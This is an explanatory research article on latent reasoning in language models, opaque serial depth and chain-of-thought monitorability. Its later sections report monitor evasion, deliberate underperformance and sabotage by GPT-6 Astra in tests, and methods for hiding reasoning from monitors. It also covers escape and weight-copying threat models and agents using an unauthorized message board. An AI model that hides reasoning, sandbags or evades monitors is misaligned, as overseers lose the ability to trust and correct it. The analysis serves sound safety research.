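A looped transformer feeds hidden states back through the same layers within a single forward pass. Huginn-0125, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers that read the input, a block of four layers that can run any number of times, and two layers that turn the result into a prediction. With 30 loops, the hidden state goes through 124 layers, though the model stores the weights of only eight. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the last two layers can make a prediction after any loop.

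### The full-bandwidth transformer

The design that Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026 keeps the sampled token and sends the hidden state along with it. At step *t*, the bottom layer receives

input<sub>*t*</sub> = (*W*<sup>H</sup> *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) ⊙ *σ*(*W*<sup>G</sup> *e*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the top-layer hidden state from the previous step, *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the embedding of the token just sampled, and the two *W*s are matrices of learned weights. The function *σ* maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each hidden-state entry reaches the bottom layer. If the hidden-state part is (2, −1, 4) and the token part is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the bottom layer receives (1.8, −0.5, 0.4).

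Wang and colleagues chose multiplication because they suspected a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if the formula added the two parts, though a small test found no sign of this. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

Feedback makes training harder because each position has to wait for the top layer at the previous position, whereas an ordinary transformer can process every position of a training text in parallel. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times. Each run processes all positions in parallel, and each run after the first takes the hidden states from the run before, shifted one position to the right. They added these extra runs only in the last quarter of training. When they used at most two runs per batch, the loop became unstable once it continued beyond its trained length. Using three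 runs for 3% of the batches kept it stable.

The models had one billion parameters. The table shows scores for the version that trained on 400 billion tokens and used the most extra runs, after further training to follow instructions. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of coding tasks. On MBPP and HumanEval, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
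|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Switching on the feedback raised every score without changing the weights, so the hidden state carries something useful. The comparison with the standard model on 400 billion tokens is less fair, because the extra runs increased the computation for the main stage of training by half, and the instruction training used three runs throughout. A standard model with the same computation could have trained on more text.

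The hidden state also replaced some of the written text. Before instruction training and without examples in the prompt, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on. The effect was weaker after instruction training or with examples. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because those examples came from ordinary models, which have to write everything out. If so, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts could shorten its solutions further, but they have not tested this.

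### A change of mind between loops

Looped models let researchers check whether anything like search happens in the hidden states. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave 260 four-option multiple-choice questions to Huginn-0125, ran it for 30 loops, and read off the probability of each option after every loop. In one question, the model was told that starfish aren't fish and had to classify them. The probabilities started out roughly equal, then "fish" took the lead before the model switched to "echinoderm".

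Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. When none of the options was right, the model never settled firmly on one.

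The paper concludes that the model is more accurate because it revises its answers. The comparison can't establish this, since the questions that lead to reversals may differ from the rest. Only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct option. The breakdown of abandoned options includes only the three wrong ones, whose shares add up to 100%, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Comparing the accuracy of the leading option before and after each reversal would be a better test.

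It is also unclear whether this is a search. The question supplies the four candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate them. The leading answer could also change without the model going back to an earlier state and trying another branch. For example, quick associations might dominate the first loops and slower calculations might outweigh them later. The study does show that looping hidden states can replace a first answer with a better one, but all 30 loops come before the first token, so they belong to one deep forward pass. The evidence comes from a single small model and questions that Cui and Ye wrote for the study.

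### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Researchers can compare these designs without training them by calculating each one's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation with no readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the calculation using a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. The four neurons work in parallel, so the layer has a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel, which counts as one operation. It then adds the four products in pairs, which takes two rounds, and replaces a negative sum with zero, for a depth of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

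In a language model, the same count reaches the thousands but barely depends on the length of the text, because summing twice as many terms takes only one more round of addition. The upper bound for Gemma 3 1B is 4,370 + 8 × log<sub>2</sub> *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations. At full context length, the bound is the 4,490 mentioned earlier.

Other designs have very different growth rates. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the number of entries in a hidden state, and *C* is the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

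| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Continuous thoughts | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Text diffusion with only tokens between steps | About the same as one forward pass |
| Memory that stores unreadable hidden states | No limit in terms of these quantities |

A text diffusion model repeatedly revises a whole block of tokens instead of writing one token at a time. In the last row, the model can read an old hidden state, process it further and store the result, so each new conversation can extend the chain.

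Recurrence does not always create a long chain, because depth is measured on the shallowest circuit that computes the same function within a size limit. Sheffield and colleagues note that Mamba, which passes a hidden state from token to token, has an equivalent parallel form only moderately deeper than a transformer. In a looped transformer, running all the layers *k* times before each token multiplies the depth by *k*. A proposed variant lets different loops share one KV cache, so an early loop on a new token could read what a late loop produced on an earlier token, and the depth would grow with every token.

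### Which steps count as readable

These numbers depend on which steps count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, propose a rule that developers can apply before training starts. A step in the computation is readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model learned in pretraining to produce something people can understand at that step, such as text, code or images.
2. The step can output only tokens that got their meaning in pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as one for the end of a text.
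3. Nobody has changed the model to treat those tokens as a different type of data.

Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer fail the second condition. The third condition rules out a workaround in which developers could train a model to translate each hidden state into a long passage of text and back again. The passages might look like language but serve only as a code for the hidden state's numbers.

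Sheffield and colleagues deliberately made the rule lenient towards ordinary training, so a trace still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning gradually turns it into gibberish. A low depth therefore means that long chains of reasoning must pass through tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow them. The count also has flaws. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, a high depth because of long chains of operations that take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues don't consider worrying.

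They do consider the full-bandwidth transformer especially worrying. Yet Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no asymptotic depth to decoding, meaning that the total depth grows at the same rate as before. Both are right, because they measure different lengths. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

*L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *d* + log<sub>2</sub> *S* + 17),

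where *d* is the number of entries in a hidden state and *S* is the number of tokens in the context. With 100 layers, 16,384 entries and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000.

If such a model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of operations is about 9 million long, with a readable token after every 9,000. A full-bandwidth transformer of the same size has a chain of about the same length. Its tokens are just as readable, but the chain can run through the hidden states and bypass all 1,000 of them, so all 9 million operations are opaque. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open models with an ordinary written trace.

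The models that Wang and colleagues trained seem to have used very little of the depth their design allows. In one test, the researchers took the text of four finished answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal states without replaying the answers token by token. Three parallel runs recovered the contents of the KV cache to within about 1.2%, and the reconstruction led to the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three runs are at most three times as deep as one forward pass, so they should not have been able to reproduce the states if the model had depended on a hidden chain of reasoning hundreds of tokens long. However, training had used at most three runs, and reinforcement learning on long problems might teach a larger model to use more of the available depth.

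DiffusionGemma, Google's text diffusion model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a mixture of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound of 608,016 on the model's opaque serial depth if these mixtures are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the mixtures are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

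To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues cut each mixture down to either its eight most likely tokens or the tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final word, close alternatives to it, or words that ended up nearby. This is good evidence that the mixtures in this model hold little that people can't read.

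This result may not apply to other models. Engels and colleagues stress that DiffusionGemma's design keeps the mixtures close to the embeddings of real words, and that a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could make them much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep because they doubt that methods for reading hidden states will keep up as models grow. Readable snapshots also don't fully explain how the model gets from one to the next. Any token in the block can change at any step, and later words can influence earlier ones, so a search could be harder to follow here than in a trace written from beginning to end.

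### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Hidden depth became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some reports said the model had a looped design, and TNW (2026) mentions others that OpenAI may have deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these reports.

TNW quotes one reaction to the news: "This seems extremely concerning." It also reports that people on both sides of the argument had signed the same position paper a year earlier. That paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), warned that the ability to oversee models through their written reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author.

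Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also said that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as that of GPT-4.

This statement is consistent with a looped design, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one that runs 120 layers once. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They estimate that even a doubling would match years of growth in ordinary models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth from the comparison.

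The meaning of "computation graph" matters even more. If the term covers everything between one readable token and the next, the statement rules out any design that passes hidden states through a long answer. If it refers to a single forward pass, a full-bandwidth transformer would also satisfy the statement, because each of its passes is no deeper than usual. Sheffield and colleagues take Pachocki to mean something like opaque serial depth, and the reports they cite concern loops within a pass, not feedback between tokens. Still, OpenAI could settle the matter by reporting the figure under a published definition. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their designs secret report their models' depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

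Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the architecture made Astra harder to oversee. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

### How readable the traces remain

OpenAI itself reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an overseer can learn less from Astra's trace than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decline can't come only from Astra writing less.

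OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is weak support, because well-hidden reasoning would be hard to find. Tasks that need little written reasoning are also no longer trivial, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

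OpenAI also measures whether a model can change its reasoning trace on request. In the method described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Earlier models were very bad at this. GPT-5.2 used the forbidden word "XOR", noted its mistake in the trace, and then used the word four more times. In a study of more than 13 models, most followed such instructions in less than 10% of cases.

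According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the system card gives these figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Longer traces are harder for models to control, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's published score of 0.3%, which is for traces of 10,000 characters, isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

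A model that can control the wording of its reasoning trace can't necessarily reason without one. It may avoid the word "chromosome" and still have to write out every step of its argument. Another OpenAI finding, reported by Financial Express, is more relevant to hidden planning. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. The planning in those attacks must have happened inside forward passes or through the tool results. An overseer can read those results to see what the model tried, but can't tell from them why.

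In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of why monitorability had declined between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the study links the decline to architectural decisions, training methods, efforts to save computation and growing capabilities. If the report is accurate, OpenAI considers architecture one of the causes, but the report doesn't mention loops or any other specific design. The study also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors, so a high control score is only an indirect sign of risk.

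The pressure to save computation may be the hardest of these causes to remove. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to oversee but needed more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a reason to prefer the short trace. OpenAI also found in 2025 that longer traces made models easier to monitor, and that monitors given the trace did far better than those given only actions and outputs.

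A later British test found the opposite. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full trace. The published material doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. Plausible reasons in the trace might persuade the checker that nothing is wrong. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It couldn't test a checker from another company for comparison, because OpenAI had asked it to temporarily process the full traces only with OpenAI's own models.

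## What a certificate about single passes can support

Suppose researchers prove that no forward pass of a certain model carries out a search, whatever the input. The developer might then argue as follows:

1. No forward pass of the model searches.
2. Every output of the system comes from forward passes of the model.
3. Therefore, the system does not search.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The argument takes something that holds for each part and applies it to the whole, a mistake known as the fallacy of composition.

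Some inferences from parts to whole are valid. Fallacy Files, a reference site on faulty reasoning, uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "expansive" for a property that a whole must have if all its parts have it. Visibility is expansive, but invisibility isn't, because visible objects consist of atoms too small to see. The absence of search isn't expansive either. In the seven-node tree, each step was only a lookup, but together the steps made up a depth-first search.

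Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* gives the example of a machine whose parts are all in perfect condition but which won't work if someone has assembled it wrongly or put a good carburettor into the wrong car. Inspecting each part separately can't reveal the fault, which lies in how the parts fit together. In a language model, the written tokens, the KV cache and the scaffold connect the passes, and the first premise covers none of them.

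To make the argument valid, the developer would have to add the premise that nothing connecting the passes stores, evaluates or chooses among candidates. Whether that is true depends on the product, so a proof about the model can't establish it. Nor does a search in a transcript refute the certificate, because a system can search even if none of its individual passes does.

### One certified model in three products

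Suppose a company builds three products on the certified model, which has 100 layers. The first labels e-mails as fraudulent or harmless with a single token. The second is a chat assistant that writes up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The third is a coding agent that writes 100 candidate fixes for a bug, runs a test suite on each and submits one that passes.

| | E-mail classifier | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
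|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | None between e-mails | The trace and the KV cache | Stored candidates and test results |
| Evaluator | None | Checks that the model writes in its trace | The test suite |
| Iteration budget | 1 pass | 2,000 passes | 100 candidates, or 50,000 passes at 500 tokens each |
| What the certificate warrants | The label does not come from a search | No single pass searches, but the trace may contain a search | No single pass searches, but the system searches by design |

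The classifier's whole computation is one pass, so a claim about a single pass covers all of it. That claim doesn't show that the labels are right, or that the model hasn't learned a rule that favours certain senders.

The chat assistant can chain up to 200,000 layers through its trace. If it wrote one node per token, it could traverse a tree of 1,000 nodes using only lookups. The certificate doesn't show whether it does anything like this.

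For the coding agent, the certificate is true but nearly irrelevant, because any gain from testing 100 candidates instead of one comes from the loop, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The certificate has to count everything the network computes over the full context as one pass, including the states that earlier passes left in the KV cache. Otherwise, it would not rule out a search split across passes. For example, one pass could work out candidate A, the next could work out candidate B, and a third could read both from the cache and compare them. None of the three contains a complete search, and the candidates need not appear in the text.

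### Why long planning has to touch the text

A certificate about single passes is more useful when people can read the tokens that connect the passes. If a model can't do long planning inside one pass, it has to plan through written tokens, where an overseer can log the planning and stop it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this argument, which depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning.

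A hard task requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results. In an ordinary transformer, only written tokens carry results from the top layer back to the bottom, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. Pretraining also teaches models to use words much as people do, so people can by default understand what a model writes. The paper calls this combination the "externalized reasoning property". Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down after each tenth of the plot, and an overseer could catch it.

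A limit on opaque serial depth carries over from the passes to the system, so this argument doesn't commit the fallacy of composition. If no pass contains an opaque chain longer than 9,000 operations, and only readable tokens connect the passes, then the system doesn't contain one either. Sheffield and colleagues note that this remains true when a model replaces its context with a written summary, stores memories as text or exchanges text messages with other agents.

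The argument depends on three conditions. The first is that the task is hard enough to need more serial steps than one pass provides. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* leaves open whether the most serious harms meet this condition. It describes this as likely for harms that require planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. But as people entrust more high-stakes decisions to AI systems, more harmful actions will take little reasoning. For example, a model that approves payments could do damage with one token.

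The second condition is a readable trace, which a depth limit alone doesn't guarantee. A chain of 1,000 layers in a model with 100 layers could pass through as few as nine tokens, which carry at most 153 bits and could all be unremarkable word choices. The main protection is the model's tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, which training can weaken. The paper lists several possible causes, including much more reinforcement learning on final answers and rewards for how the trace looks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in principle hide a computation undetectably in its text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

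The third condition is that no loop lets hidden states bypass the text. *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* distinguishes a categorical rule, which forbids any loop through hidden states, from a threshold, which limits the total number of serial steps between readable tokens. The post favors the categorical rule, which is easier to check from a description of the design. The threshold fits the necessity argument better, because the room for hidden planning depends on the total number of serial steps, whether or not the layers loop. But there is no agreed way to choose the limit.

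When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a model may still tend to think out loud, and a monitor can catch some misbehaviour by reading the trace. But a harmless-looking trace on such a task is weak evidence of safety, since the model could have done the harmful reasoning inside its forward passes.

### A safety case with two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns the necessity argument into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't carry out a specific dangerous task without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made the task possible. The argument requires only that the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without alerting the monitor, so the trace can be an incomplete or inaccurate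 record of how the model reached its answer.

Tests of the first part can overestimate or underestimate the model. If testers block only the reasoning section, the model can reason in its answer instead, and its score will overstate what it can do without writing. If they block all text, they may miss what the model could do with extra filler tokens. The model might also do badly on purpose.

For the second part, Schulz recommends a method from Emmons and colleagues, who gave models more and more help in evading a monitor. Prompts that suggested specific ways to hide the reasoning had some success, and prompts found by automated search worked better. With enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that tests for a widely deployed model must include every kind of help that a prompt can give, because the model may come across descriptions of these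 methods while it is in use, including in the research papers.

A certificate of no search could support the first part of the case but couldn't replace it, because a model might be able to produce a dangerous procedure from memory without searching. Each case also covers only one danger, such as the model copying itself to another server. The developer needs a separate argument for any way the model could cause a catastrophe without readable reasoning.

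### Code added after the proof

A developer, a customer or an attacker can put new code around certified weights without changing the weights. For example, a spammer who rewrites a message until an e-mail classifier accepts it is using the classifier as the evaluator in a search, even though the classifier still runs only one pass per message.

Chess programs show how much outside code can add. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares players with and without tree search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each have a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which judges positions. The last two rows show the paper's own transformer and Stockfish 16, the search program that supplied the transformer's training data.

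| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

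Tree search raised Leela's rating by 440 points over its value network alone. By the usual rating formula, the player with search would score about 93% against the player without it, although both use the same weights. Someone who had tested only the networks would have badly underestimated the complete player.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformer as playing without explicit search, which is accurate for the network but less so for the whole player. The network receives a position and one possible move, and predicts the chance of winning. Ordinary code runs it on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest prediction. This is a search one move deep, outside the forward pass. In games on the website Lichess, the code also checked whether a move would cause a draw by repetition, and it consulted Stockfish when the five best moves all looked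 like near-certain wins.

Comparing moves outside the network may account for little of the player's strength. In tests with smaller networks, a version that chose its move in a single pass solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while the version that compared moves solved 83.3%. But Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the second version's much larger training set.

### Goals outside the weights

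The chess code plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. If someone changed "highest" to "lowest", the same network would guide a player that tries to lose. Nobody could tell from the weights which version was in use.

In the coding agent, the goal comes from the test suite. If the tests measure speed but not security, the loop will select fast code whether or not it is secure. In a chat assistant, the goal may come from the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worried about objectives that training hides inside a network. A certificate of no search addresses that worry, but it does not protect against a harmful instruction or a badly designed test.

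People can read goals that sit outside the weights, such as those in a prompt or a test suite, and can change them without retraining the model. But a safety review that examines only the model will miss them.

### Search results trained into the weights

Training can move the results of a search back into single passes, and AlphaZero's training depends on this. A tree search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training adjusts the network towards those moves. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves. After many rounds, the network can choose in one pass moves that it once needed a search to find.

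Ruoss and colleagues carried out one large round of a similar process, with Stockfish as the teacher. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. The transformer learned to predict these evaluations. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. It also did well on chess puzzles, and memorization can't explain this because only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. It remained well below Stockfish, so the transfer was incomplete.

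These results don't show whether the transformer searches internally, but another chess network does at least look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela's policy network represents future moves and that these representations affect the move it chooses. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, which is close to a search inside one pass.

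Finding such a mechanism isn't enough to predict how a network will behave. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the look-ahead doesn't decide the outcome, and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead.

Retraining may create a search inside the forward pass, which would make the certificate false. It may also give the network learned rules that work as well as a search, which would leave the certificate true but much less reassuring. Either could happen to a language model trained on the best results of its own searches, so a certificate should apply only to the exact weights the researchers examined.

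The depth limit lasts longer because, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, training a model to do several written steps in one pass adds no layers to the network and so doesn't increase its opaque serial depth. But the limit doesn't stop a better-trained network from accomplishing more within the same depth.

### The case for reading agency from single passes

Some researchers treat the limits of single passes as evidence about whether a model could pursue aims of its own. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff reported that GPT-5.5 had a three-minute time horizon without written reasoning. By another measure, it could answer questions that took an older model, o3-mini, about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

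Ward and colleagues argue that three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested. They think it is probably not enough for complex, long-term reasoning about power, such as deciding to collude with copies of itself or to behave well only to get through training. They also suggest that models which reason mostly without text could drift away from human ways of thinking, which would make them harder to understand and perhaps more likely to scheme. They note that they measure how much a model could do unseen, not how much it does.

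This argument is good for a model that has to work out its plan each time. It is weaker if training has already built in a harmful tendency, because the model could then act on a learned rule without deriving it, as a chess network can play a strong move without searching.

The limit can also change quickly. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The size of the jump is uncertain. The median horizon was only two to three minutes on the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable figure for Astra, but that median excludes the benchmarks Astra has mastered.

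A commenter on the estimate argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help. The commenter added that a model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes of hidden reasoning would not be enough to plan an escape and evade good monitors, if the developers are competent and the measurements are genuine.

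An ordinary transformer can have the same hidden thought at every token, but this repetition helps less than the first commenter suggests, because the thoughts can't build on one another beyond the depth of one pass unless something reaches the text. In an agent, the text includes tool calls, their results and any files the agent writes, so an overseer needs to log those as well as the reasoning trace.

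### What a claim about the whole loop would cover

For the coding agent, the claim that the system does not search is false, and making it true would defeat the purpose of the product. A more useful claim would limit the search. It might state that the agent considers only changes to one program, judges them by a fixed set of tests, stops after 100 candidates and records every candidate. To support such a claim, someone would have to examine:

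- the exact weights, with a new examination after any retraining
- the scaffold, including what each call receives and what the code stores or discards
- everything that carries information between passes, and whether people can read it
- the prompts and tests that set the goal, and how often the tests accept wrong answers
- the limits on tokens, candidates, sub-agents and time, and whether code outside the model enforces them
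- the tools, including any program that the model can write and run.

Opaque serial depth covers only part of this list. Sheffield and colleagues apply it to whole systems, including agents with stored memories and groups of agents that communicate. But they exclude from the system any computer the model uses through tool calls. If a model writes a search program and runs it, the search can examine millions of positions without adding to the measured depth.

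The system's boundary also has to hold in practice. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board, so a limit of 100 candidates per agent would still have let the group try about 120,000.
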